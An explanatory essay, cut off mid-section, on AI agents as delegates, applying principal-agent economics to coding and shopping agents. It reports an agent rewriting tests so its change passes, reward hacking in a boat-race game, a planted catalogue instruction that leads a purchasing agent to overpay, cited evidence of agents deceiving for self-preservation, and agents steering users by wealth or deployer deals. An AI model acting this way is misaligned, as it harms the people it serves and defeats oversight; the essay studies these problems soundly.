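# AI agents as delegates: the principal-agent problem and the limits of human oversight

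## What is a principal-agent problem, and what is an AI agent?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on its behalf. The principal cannot see everything the agent does and knows, and cannot assume the agent will make the choices the principal would have made. Shareholders have this problem with company managers, clients with their lawyers, and house sellers with their estate agents. Economists began building a general theory of the problem in the 1970s, after judges had spent more than a century working out the duties that agents owe. AI agents are AI systems that plan and take actions towards a goal with limited human involvement, which makes them a new kind of delegate. Software developers adopted them early, and software development provides the richest evidence on how such delegation works in practice.

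Suppose an online shop's payment system sometimes charges a customer twice. A manager describes the bug to a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and changes software, and asks for a fix. Forty minutes later, the agent returns a 600-line change across a dozen files, with a short summary. Every automated test passes. The manager did not write the payment code, has other changes waiting, and must decide whether to let this one go live.

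The manager is the principal. The passing tests are some evidence that the fix works, but they cover only the situations somebody thought to test. The agent may have fixed the cause of the double charge. But it may have suppressed an error message, blocked legitimate repeat purchases along with the duplicates, or rewritten a test that the change would otherwise have failed. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) contrasts compilers, which translate code mechanically, with coding agents, which have to infer whatever the instructions left open and can modify their own tests.

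Economists divide what the principal cannot see into hidden action and hidden information. Hidden action, or moral hazard, means the principal observes some results of the work but not the work itself. In the payment case, the hidden action is what the agent did during the forty minutes, including which files it read, which commands it ran, and whether it reproduced the double charge. Hidden information, or adverse selection, means the agent has relevant knowledge or traits that the principal cannot observe, often ones it had before the job began. The manager may have seen this agent do well on web pages but not know how well it handles payments.

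In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt compares the manager's position to an employer's. A job candidate knows more about his own competence than the firm does, and the firm may struggle to judge his work even after it is done. The comparison is a little loose, because the candidate knows his weaknesses. Kolt calls it an open scientific question what an AI agent "knows" and whether it reports that accurately. The information a manager lacks about an AI agent may therefore be unavailable to everyone, including its developer.

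Hidden action is also different with AI agents. There is little record of how a human contractor spends an afternoon, while software can record every command a coding agent runs. Much of the agent's behavior stays hidden only because reading the record takes time and a list of commands doesn't show why the agent chose them.

### What delegation costs

The standard accounting comes from Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, who were writing about company managers and the shareholders whose money they spend. They defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more principals engage another person to perform a service for them, and in doing so delegate some authority to decide. If both sides pursue their own advantage, the agent will sometimes decide against the principal's interest, and preventing that is never free. The total is the agency cost:

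agency cost = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Monitoring is what the principal spends to keep the agent to its task. Jensen and Meckling include budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee that it will not harm the principal, or that it will compensate the principal if it does. Residual loss is the money value of the divergence that remains after both sides have done as much monitoring and bonding as is worthwhile for them.

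In the payment case, monitoring includes spending hours reading the 600 lines, writing an extra test for the double charge, and enforcing a rule that the agent must ask before it touches customer data. Residual loss includes the customers the shop still charges twice in some situation the tests missed, the legitimate orders the new code refuses, and the work of changing those 600 lines next year.

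Bonding is harder to apply to a coding agent, which has no money or anything else of its own to forfeit. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, interpret it as built-in constraints on what the agent can do. The coding agent might work on a copy of the code, have no password to the live payment system, and be unable to put its own change into service. These limits take time to set up and slow the work, a burden that falls on the agent's developer or the manager's firm. Strictly, a limit that the manager imposes is an operating rule, which counts as monitoring in the 1976 scheme. For AI agents, it is more useful to class such limits as bonding, whoever bears the burden, because they hold whether or not anyone is watching.

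The parts of the agency cost trade off against each other. Suppose an unreviewed change carries an expected loss of $2,000 in refunds and lost business. A careful review costs $300 of an engineer's time and cuts the expected loss to $500, so the agency cost falls from $2,000 to $800. A second reviewer costs another $300 but cuts the loss only to $400, which raises the agency cost to $1,000. The manager should stop at one reviewer and accept that some errors will get through. Some residual loss is therefore not proof of bad management. It becomes a concern if the price of review rises, or if the number of changes grows faster than the supply of reviewers.

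Jensen and Meckling derived all this from self-interest, and it is unclear how much self-interest an AI agent has. Darapaneni and colleagues assume none and argue that residual loss appears anyway, because instructions are incomplete, the agent takes in material the principal never sees, and the principal observes outcomes without the reasoning behind them. In their hypothetical example, a purchasing agent reads a vendor's catalogue page containing a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, then places forty orders at a fifth above the market price before the monthly review. Kolt is more cautious about assuming that AI agents lack self-interest, and describes the evidence of self-interested behaviour in current agents as limited but growing. Either way, Jensen and Meckling's accounting applies to AI agents more easily than the formal models of incentives, which need an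 agent that responds to pay.

### What makes a system an AI agent

Computer scientists, lawyers and economists use the word "agent" differently. Computer scientists apply it to almost anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Lawyers mean a person who has agreed to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. Under the standard American restatement of agency law, which Kolt cites, a computer program cannot at present be an agent in this sense. The economic meaning is looser than the legal one and fits a coding agent well enough, because somebody has delegated a task to it, along with some of the decisions.

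An AI agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which developers call scaffolding. Kolt groups what the scaffolding adds under planning, memory and tool use. In the payment case, the model receives the manager's description and produces a first step, perhaps searching for the function that charges cards. The scaffolding runs the search and returns the result to the model as text. The model then produces another step, such as opening a file, editing it or running the tests, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another action. Nobody wrote the sequence in advance, and each step involves a choice the manager did not make. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) therefore did not count tools that only auto-complete code as agents when they recruited developers to interview for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*.

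Delegation of this kind spread quickly. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31% of developers reported using AI agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 put the share at 59%. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures, along with results from its own survey of 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Half used agents every day, 53% let the agent work with high autonomy on testing, and 34% did so on planning. The researchers surveyed only people who already used agents and did not aim for a representative sample, so their results cannot be used to estimate how many people use agents.

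Volume is harder to establish. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, from October 2026, cites a developer whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000. This is one person's account, but at that rate the manager's 600-line change would take a morning or less.

### How people supervise agents

Software teams had a procedure for checking each other's work long before AI agents existed. An author changes a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge that copy into the shared codebase. The pull request shows a "diff", the lines added and removed, and usually triggers automated tests. In code review, someone other than the author, or some other system, examines the change, asks questions, and approves it or sends it back. After approval, the team merges the change, and it eventually reaches customers. A coding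 agent can open a pull request as a colleague would, and the manager's 600 lines would normally arrive in one.

If oversight means people's ability to see, judge, correct and stop what an agent does, reviewing the finished output is only one form of it. The manager could also have approved individual actions. Many coding agents pause for approval before they run a command or open a sensitive file. Wu and colleagues distinguish approving actions from reviewing code, because an action can do harm that never appears in the code. For example, a command can delete data, or an agent can read a file of passwords without leaving a trace in the diff. In their survey, 63% of respondents required an approval or a warning before risky actions, and 56% inspected diffs when they reviewed the code.

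A log of the agent's steps would let the manager reconstruct the forty minutes afterwards, but only 20% of the respondents reported logging or auditing what their agents did. The remaining option is an alarm, such as an alert when duplicate charges or refund requests rise above their usual level. The team then withdraws the change. Nobody has to read anything while things go well, but some customers have already paid twice by the time the alarm goes off.

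Much supervision happens before there is anything to check. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Besides monitoring the agent in real time and reviewing its work afterwards, these developers set controls before giving it the first instruction and worked out plans with it. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 developers at work on their own projects and divided supervision into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand, and updating the reusable instructions that will guide the agent next time. Developers repeat stages as needed, so a fault found in review leads back to teaching and another attempt. Both studies chose experienced developers, and a newcomer's supervision probably has fewer stages. The studies suggest that an hour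 spent on the plan can replace some of the hours spent reviewing the diff. If the manager had asked to see the agent's approach first, the agent might have returned a 60-line change.

### Three questions that run together

People who worry about AI agents often confuse three questions: whether the agent's goals match their own, whether they can tell what it did, and whether they have time to check. Any one of these can be a problem even when the other two are not.

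Asking whether an agent "wants" what its principal wants means asking whether its training and instructions produce behaviour that serves the principal's goal. This requires no theory of machine desires. Computer scientists call this the alignment problem, and Kolt treats it as a principal-agent problem under another name. He worries that capable agents will achieve the goals people can measure at the expense of those they can't. Passing the tests, for example, is much easier to measure than never turning away an honest customer. In current practice, the mismatch is mostly mundane. When Wu and colleagues asked why developers stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, 51% said it had changed more than they requested, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

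A principal needs evidence to tell what the agent did. This requires verification, which means establishing that the work does what the principal wanted, not just that it looks right or passes a given test. Even a perfectly directed agent can hand over 600 lines of code that the manager could not judge in a whole week, because the manager does not understand the payment system. The principal may also lack evidence about the agent's aims. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that developers, platforms or advertisers may act as "shadow principals" who shape an agent's behaviour without the user noticing.

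The reviewer's time is a separate constraint. Even a competent reviewer may not open a clear diff or a complete log when nine more pull requests are waiting. Neither better training for the agent nor a more detailed log gives the reviewer more time, and the more detailed log may take longer to read.

The less a principal can check an agent's work, the more depends on the agent's aims being right. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in 1960, in a passage Kolt quotes, that people who start a machine that acts too fast and irrevocably for them to interfere had better be quite sure they gave it the purpose they really desire. A manager who merges the 600 lines unread is close to that position. The team can usually reverse the merge, but it cannot undo the charges made in the meantime.

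## How much of the economic theory applies to AI agents?

A manager who has no time to read 600 lines of code might instead try to make careless work unprofitable. Economists have a standard model of how to do this with a human agent. The model is small enough to work through in full, and doing so shows which of its results depend on the agent being human.

### A hidden-action example

Suppose the online shop hires a human contractor to stop the double charges. A fix that works is worth $4,000 to the shop, and one that fails is worth nothing. The chance of success is 0.8 if the contractor works carefully and 0.5 if he doesn't. Working carefully takes extra time and effort, which he values at $300. The manager can see whether the fix works but not how carefully the contractor worked, and can pay him only if the fix works.

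Care is worth buying, since it raises the expected value of the job from 20 to 32 at a cost of 3. If the manager could see it, the shop would pay 3 for it and keep 29. Because the manager can't, the bonus for success, *b*, has to be large enough that the contractor prefers to be careful:

0.8*b* − 3 ≥ 0.5*b*, so *b* ≥ 10

A bonus of 10, paid with probability 0.8, costs the shop 8 on average. Care costs the contractor 3, so he gains 5. That 5 is the agency rent, the amount beyond the agent's costs that the principal must pay to get careful work it cannot observe.

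| Arrangement | Chance of success | Expected pay | Contractor's gain | Shop keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, no care | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Care visible, shop pays for it | 0.8 | 3 | 0 | 29 |
| Care hidden, bonus of 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 5 | 24 |

*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) lists three constraints that such a deal normally has to meet. The agent must do at least as well by accepting as by refusing (individual rationality). The action the principal wants must be the agent's own best choice (incentive compatibility). And the principal cannot make the agent pay (limited liability). A bonus of 3.75 would be enough to get the contractor to accept careful work, but it takes 10 to make careful work his best choice.

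Limited liability lets him keep the difference. Suppose he could put down a deposit of 5 and collect 10 on success. He would be just as willing to take care, his expected gain would fall to zero, and the shop would keep 29. *Providing Certainty* (2026) gives the general result that, in standard hidden-action models, an agent without limited liability earns no rent, because the principal can lower the wage for every outcome.

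The rent is a transfer from the shop to the contractor, and together they gain 29 whether or not the manager can see the care. Waste appears when the job is worth less. If a working fix were worth only 20, care would add 6 in expected value and cost 3, so it would still be worth having. But the manager would have to pay 8 to get it, leaving the shop with 8, compared with 10 from careless work with no bonus. The manager would therefore settle for careless work, and the shop and contractor would together miss out on a net gain of 3, which is called residual loss.

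### Replacing the contractor with an AI agent

Economic theory assumes that the contractor dislikes effort. A coding agent doesn't get tired, but careful work uses more computation. If the provider (the company that runs the agent) charges a flat price, it pays for that computation itself, so it gains by using a cheaper model or stopping early. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) treats the agent's choice of a language model and a budget of tokens (the fragments of text by which providers measure computation) as the hidden action. The principal sees only the output. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) describes related work, including an audit method by Cai and colleagues for checking whether a provider serves the model it advertises.

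The worked example fits the provider well because a company has costs and wants money. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), where the provider is the agent, an affordable inspection that reveals which model it used removes the moral hazard completely. The provider can also gain from inspection when customers would not otherwise risk paying for the expensive model. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) models the AI agents themselves as maximising payment minus cost. It argues that agents may absorb their providers' goals through training or design, but acknowledges that this partly conflates agent and provider. The conflation is risky for the manager because a provider that wants money can still sell an agent that is indifferent to payment.

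Three 2026 studies found no detectable improvement in language models' performance when prompts offered incentives. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and solving small sudokus. Some prompts offered money for each correct answer, and the offers had no detectable effect. The models had almost no room to improve at addition, where they scored 100%, but they had plenty on the sudokus, where they averaged 25%. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, found that incentive wording made no detectable difference (p = 0.62) in 240 runs with two models on office-style tasks such as scheduling. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), the promise of money raised one small model's self-reported motivation before the task, but lowered it afterwards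 and slightly lowered the model's performance.

These promises were empty, so the experiments don't rule out that models respond to real rewards. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) separates the two cases. Telling a model that its work would count towards a score changed little, but building a penalty into the payoffs of a bargaining game changed its behaviour. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), Kirshner and colleagues had language models play both principal and agent in a hidden-action game. The models favoured enforceable incentive contracts over arrangements based on trust, and came closer to the economic prediction when they deliberated more. Models can evidently reason about payoffs that are part of the task. That doesn't mean a coding agent works for money, and the manager shouldn't expect the promise of a bonus to improve the payment fix.

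Su proposes a different kind of incentive. The principal must be able to set it and the agent to observe it, and it must depend on verified results and change what the agent can do or gain. Computing budgets, tool permissions and stronger models could all qualify. In Su's experiment, a policy of allocating such resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 0.60 to 1.00, at 4.8 times the cost. The result is useful, but it is weak evidence of motivation, because extra resources can improve an agent's performance whether or not they motivate it.

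The contractor can refuse the job, so his pay has to be high enough for him to accept it. Language models also decline some requests, but their training determines which ones, and offering more money doesn't change that. The shop never has to outbid another employer for the agent's time. However, the provider can refuse to supply the agent, and will eventually withdraw a service that loses money.

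Punishment works no better than pay. An AI agent owns nothing, so limited liability applies to it in full. A principal who couldn't fine a human agent would have to offer a larger rent instead, but an AI agent has no use for the rent. Developers could perhaps build an agent that cares about its own resources, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to solve. The manager can still limit future damage by withdrawing the agent's permissions or switching to another product, but this deters the agent only if something in its training makes it act to keep its position.

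Finally, the contractor will want work next year. Su proves that in a repeated relationship, an agent that values the future enough will keep up high effort, and that stronger verification or larger bonuses reduce how much it must value the future. The result requires an agent whose identity and history persist across tasks. Many coding agents start each task with little or no memory of the last one. Some personal agents now keep an account, a mailbox and long-term memory, but remembering past work doesn't by itself give an agent a stake in future work. Even in Su's simulation, which assumed that agents respond to incentives, removing the value of a continuing relationship changed the return by only 0.1%, because the bonuses were already sufficient.

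### Loss without rent

Suppose the shop pays the coding agent's computing bill of 3 directly. It doesn't need to pay the agent a bonus, so the rent of 5 disappears. If the agent succeeded with probability 0.8, the shop would keep the full 29. But if the agent misreads the task often enough to lower that probability to 0.6, the shop keeps 24 − 3 = 21. This is 8 less than the ideal, a larger loss than the contractor's rent, and nobody receives the 8.

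A larger bonus can't recover that 8. Kolt's explanation is that incentives address motivation, while AI agents often fail because they lack competence, for example when a customer-service agent meets a situation unlike anything in its training. Clearer instructions, a better model or an extra check might help. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) defines agency loss as the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system did, which covers such failures even if no one profits from them.

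### Training as an incomplete contract

Rewards do shape AI agents, but mostly during training, when developers reward some outputs over others and so change how the model behaves later. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare the reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, to an employment contract. The ideal contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody can write such a contract, because people fail to foresee some situations, drafting takes time, courts can't verify everything, and the parties often expect to renegotiate when they know more.

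Designers of reward functions have much the same difficulties. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle and hit targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable, so the practical task is to design the best incomplete reward.

Economists solve some human cases by having the principal sell the project to the agent. In the worked example, the contractor could buy the right to the proceeds for 29. He would then take care because he would keep the full 40 on success. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's equivalent is to give an AI system the principal's true objective, or at least more of it. A company might reward a photo-tagging system for its effects on users and on the company's reputation, as well as for its tags. The company would still have to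 work out what to include, which is most of the original problem.

Training forms whatever aims the model has, whereas a contract gives the contractor a reason to act against some of his aims without changing them. The contractor's bonus depends on this job, but the coding agent's training usually ended before it saw the shop's code, and it gets no reward if the fix works. The developer, not the manager, chose the training rewards, and did so with many other customers in mind, so the manager's prompt is closer to an instruction given to someone else's employee than to a contract.

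Human contracts also work better than their wording alone would allow. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward covers only boxes. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases either would walk around it. Law and custom supply an implied term against breaking things, and a worker who broke the vase would expect to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. They want AI systems to be able to consult such norms. A fixed list of norms wouldn't be enough, since breaking the vase may be right when the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment.

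They wrote this in 2018, before today's language models. Models trained on huge amounts of human writing can often infer that nobody wants the vase broken, so part of the gap has closed. They still lack knowledge of local practice. If the shop's wholesale customers routinely place the same order twice in a minute, a model can't learn that from its training.

### Rewarding only what can be measured

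Some omissions from a contract are deliberate, because rewarding one part of a job can damage the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to focus on what the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

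In the simplest version of their model, with separate and independent tasks, the best rate of incentive pay for a task is

α = *B*′ / (1 + *rC*″σ²)

where *B*′ is the value of a little more effort to the principal, *r* is the agent's aversion to risk, *C*″ is how fast the cost of extra effort rises, and σ² is the noise in the measure. With a perfect measure, σ² is zero and the agent should receive the full value of the extra effort.

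That advice fails when tasks compete for the agent's time. Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine a home-remodelling contractor who divides his time between finishing on schedule, which can be measured, and attention to detail, which can't. He doesn't mind which he spends an hour on, so any reward for punctuality leads him to spend all his time on that. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the homeowner then gets nothing. The best rate is therefore α = 0, a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. A fixed wage can work because Holmstrom and Milgrom drop the usual assumption that all work is unpleasant. Their contractor is content to work up to a point, and up to that point he will divide his time as the homeowner asks.

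In the payment fix, the tests are the measurable part. A developer that rewards a model only for passing tests will reinforce whatever passes them, whether or not it is an honest fix. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw the same lesson for AI in general, that it may be better to weaken or leave out the reward for a measurable task when the designer can't reward something else that matters.

A fixed wage has no direct equivalent in training, though, because a model that receives the same reward whatever it does learns nothing from it. The mechanism also differs, since a firm can buy more computing time for an AI agent but can't buy more of a teacher's attention in the same way. The distortion comes from what training reinforced, and with more computing time the agent may only search more thoroughly for ways to pass the tests.

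Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies transfer more easily because they don't depend on how training works. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that constraints can substitute for incentives. A firm should restrict a worker's outside activities most when it can't measure his main job well, so a salesperson on commission gets more freedom than a bureaucrat on a salary. This suggests that a coding agent should have the tightest permissions on jobs where success is least clearly defined. They also recommend giving tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that aren't to different workers. For example, someone other than the coding agent could write the tests.

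### Whether differing values cause the problem

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that, in economics, a conflict of values is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agency problem.

The worked example supports the claim that conflicting interests are not sufficient to cause a loss. When the manager can see whether the contractor takes care, the contractor would still rather skip it and the manager still wants it. But the shop pays him 3, he takes care, and nothing is lost beyond the cost of the work. This relies on a payment that changes what he does. Watching a coding agent do the wrong thing helps only if the manager can also stop or correct it.

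A principal-agent problem requires a conflict of interest if the term means a problem of incentives, but not if it means any loss from relying on a delegate who knows different things. Suppose a coding agent acts entirely in a shop's interests but blocks wholesale customers' repeat orders because nobody told it about them. The shop loses business without any conflict of values. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when principal and agent share an objective, the best possible outcome follows without incentive pay, even if the principal can't observe the returns. But their agent knows which actions serve the objective, and the coding agent doesn't.

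The broader meaning is more useful for AI agents. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, the most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task, and a theory that set those cases aside would miss much of what goes wrong. LaCroix distinguishes AI from the human case because people bring their own values to a job, while an AI agent's objectives come from its designers. In his view, nobody can specify those objectives completely, and this creates a mismatch that can cause a problem by itself.

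### Does the literature count against very large losses?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the existing research is somewhat reassuring. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) responds to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals so effectively that people gradually lose influence over their society, and in which some systems come to seek influence for themselves.

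Hanson reads this as a prediction about agency, that as AIs become more capable, they will collect so much rent and serve people so badly that people end up worse off. He finds it more plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in line with the activity. If every value and cost in the worked example doubles, the rent rises from 5 to 10, but the shop's share also rises from 24 to 48.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, dispute Hanson's reading of Christiano. They asked Christiano, who said he didn't expect unusually high rents. In his view, ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively rich, and the harm would come later, through conflict or humanity's shrinking share of influence. Agency models cover how much an agent earns on the job, but not what it does with its earnings. Carlier and Davidson concede that Hanson's interpretation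 was reasonable given Christiano's original wording.

They also doubt that any general rule describes how rents scale. More complex tasks tend to raise rents, while competition between easily copied AI agents might lower them. Wei Dai, commenting on their essay, asked why competition wouldn't eliminate rents altogether, and they softened a claim that agents will inevitably earn some. The worked example shows how a rent can survive competition. A rival contractor who offers to work for a bonus of 9 would work carelessly, because that bonus is too small to make care worthwhile. Competition removes the rent only if contractors can also put down deposits, or if some of them find care cheaper.

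Hanson lists many things that make agency problems harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, impatience and agents who can coordinate, but greater intelligence is not among them. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, which he equates with being infinitely smart, and these models still predict only modest rents for the agents.

Carlier and Davidson answer that in these models the principal is usually perfectly rational too, and knows everything the agent could do. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a hypothetical case that the usual assumptions exclude, loosely based on one in a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A principal with carbon capture in mind rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide, not realising that the agent could also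 earn the reward by using another chemical reaction that would indirectly kill everyone. Garrett thought economists gave such cases little attention because the conclusion is so immediate, and he warned against taking the literature to mean that they can't happen.

Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a monarch, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom, and he suspects that the child does better with smarter agents. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector, the future Richard III, took his throne in 1483. This one case is weak evidence, since adult rulers also lost their thrones to subordinates and neither side of the debate compares the rates. But Edward's problem was that nobody could hold Richard to his duties, whereas most principal-agent models assume that a court can enforce an agent's duties. Carlier and Davidson attribute this objection to Stuart Armstrong,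 and they think people would promptly stop using AIs they couldn't hold to a contract. A commenter replied that this assumes people would find out in time, which is part of what is in dispute.

In the comments, Hanson objected that he had never called the literature strong evidence against high rents. He claimed that the burden of proof falls on anyone who thinks AI is radically different. He added that critics can call the models of any theory brittle, and that principals in human agency relationships are already unaware of many things. Carlier and Davidson replied that the economists they consulted expected to learn little from modelling unawareness. They accepted that unawareness on the scale of an AI catastrophe would break with past experience, and that this counts against the scenario.

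Hanson is right that the literature contains no general finding that smarter agents are worse for their principals. His inference from modest rents to limited harm is weaker. An AI agent may earn no rent and still leave its principal with a large residual loss, so even a firm result about rents would not show that the damage is limited.

### Agents without interests, and agents far abler than their principals

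There is a case for dropping the framework altogether. If an AI agent has no interests, thinking about incentives and shirking leads the manager towards the wrong remedy, because the manager looks for a motive when the fault is an instruction that left out the wholesale customers.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's answer requires no theory of machine interests. They call a system "weakly strategic" if its stated reward differs from what people want, because it will then act to increase its reward even when that reduces the value to people. The boat that circled the targets was weakly strategic in this sense. Rauba and colleagues go further and cite evidence that agents built on language models acquire goals such as self-preservation and will deceive people to pursue them. To the extent that this happens, the conflict of interest is real and the older theory applies more directly. For an ordinary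 coding agent, it seems sensible to keep the economics of hidden information and incomplete instructions, and to use the economics of pay only where changing rewards demonstrably changes behaviour.

A large gap in ability is harder for the theory to accommodate. To work out that the bonus should be 10, the manager in the worked example had to know that care raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 and costs 3. A principal whose agent is far more capable may not know such figures, or even what actions are possible. Carlier and Davidson still think new models could estimate how much rent AI agents might earn. They are pessimistic about modelling catastrophic surprises, because the modeller would have to assume the very actions in question.

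Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest, more speculatively, that economists' work on private information could help. A badly aligned system has more to lose from being overruled than a well-aligned one, so a system's willingness to ask for human input might reveal something about its aims. They acknowledge that a strategic system could ask often about decisions where it has little to lose from correction, and make the rest without asking.

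They also draw on a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to decide in practice. The manager has formal authority over the 600 lines, but as long as nobody at the shop understands them, the coding agent has most of the real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal can sometimes gain by staying uninformed, because an agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. If a coding agent investigates because of its training and instructions, regardless of what the manager knows, the manager doesn't have this reason to stay uninformed.

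## Whom does an AI agent work for?

The manager gave the coding agent its task, but other people had already shaped how the agent would do it. A developer trained the model. A deployer, the company that offers the agent to customers, wrote its standing instructions and chose its tools. The owners of those tools can influence the search results, documentation and other information the agent receives from them. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that this division of control breaks the one-to-one relationship between principal and agent that agency law assumes.

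The standing instructions usually reach the model as a system prompt, text that the deployer adds to each request and the user doesn't normally see. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, note that the February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranks the platform's instructions first, those of the business building on it second, and the user's third. This ranking has a legitimate purpose, since a shop that puts a customer-service agent on its website doesn't want customers to talk the agent into giving away goods. But shoppers who think of an agent as their own may not realise that somebody else's instructions override theirs.

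### One agent, several principals

Economists use the term "common agency" when several principals separately try to influence the same agent. Each principal makes its own arrangement with the agent and can undo what another has paid for, unlike business partners who hire a lawyer together.

Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks a shopping agent to buy an item for under $500. One seller offers it for $425 and another for $450. The agent buys the $450 one because its deployer has a deal with that seller.

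A made-up example shows how such a deal could arise. Suppose the item costs the cheaper seller $390 to supply and the more expensive seller $400. Before any commission, the cheaper seller would make $35 on the sale and the more expensive seller $50, and each would pay the deployer up to that amount to win it. The more expensive seller wins by offering a commission of $36. It keeps $14, the deployer earns $36, and the user pays $25 more than necessary. Together, the user, the deployer and the two sellers are $10 worse off, because the item came from the seller with higher costs.

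The user could in principle join the bidding, but in practice doesn't know there is an auction. If the cheaper seller offered its full $35 and the user added $16, their combined $51 would beat anything the more expensive seller could afford. The user would then pay $16 to save $25, even though the agent was supposed to look for the best price anyway. A monthly subscription gives the deployer the same income whichever seller the agent picks, so only the commission affects the choice.

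The seller only has to persuade the deployer, which receives the commission and writes the system prompt, so it doesn't matter that language models don't respond to offers of money.

Advertising creates a milder version of the same conflict because, unlike a hidden commission, a labelled ad can appear below an answer without changing it. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Google shows ads in AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, and that OpenAI is testing ads below ChatGPT's responses for some users of its Free and Go plans. Anthropic has said that advertisers will not influence Claude's responses or place links beside them.

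*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants, in which a chatbot that actively promoted randomly chosen e-books got many more people to select them than ordinary search placement did. When participants could choose between keeping their book and taking $1, the groups did not differ significantly, so the experiments did not show that people who used the chatbot valued their books less.

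Publishers also have a stake in what agents do, because they want their ads to reach readers. Users would rather not see the ads, and the companies that run agents gain nothing by passing them on. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests either sharing ad revenue with those companies or legally requiring them to carry the ads. Either measure would settle the dispute between publishers and agent companies, but largely against users' interests.

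A shopping website can influence an agent without paying the agent's deployer. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents in simulated marketplaces that put the platform's preferred products at the top of the default ranking and give them badges, discount labels and low-stock notices. All of these cues are truthful, and the agent can re-sort the results. Even so, according to *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), the share of purchases that were best for the user fell sharply.

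Agents can also correct a platform's bias. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested how language models choose among sellers of the same product, using data from Amazon. Amazon's BuyBox algorithm, which picks the default seller, heavily favoured products that Amazon sold or shipped itself. The models gave price and ratings more weight than BuyBox did.

### Agents that act on signs of wealth

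An agent can work against its user even if nobody pays or instructs it to. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families as personal assistants. Each model recommended five options from a fixed list of 200, which contained either flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans or PhD programmes in computer science. Prices were the same for every user, so an agent could change what a user would pay only by recommending different options.

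The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in their finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each characteristic had two levels, and the users covered every combination (2⁵ = 32). Every wealthy Alex therefore had a poor counterpart who was the same in the other four respects. Over about 325,000 trials, the researchers varied what the user asked for and how the agent could learn about the user. They measured

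gap = average price recommended to wealthy users − average price recommended to poor users

When the agents could look up the user's profile, eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every category where they gave usable answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest overall effect, with gaps of $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance, compared with $92 and $122 for GPT-5.5. Access to personal information raised the average recommended fare by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor ones, relative to the fares recommended by agents that knew nothing about the user.

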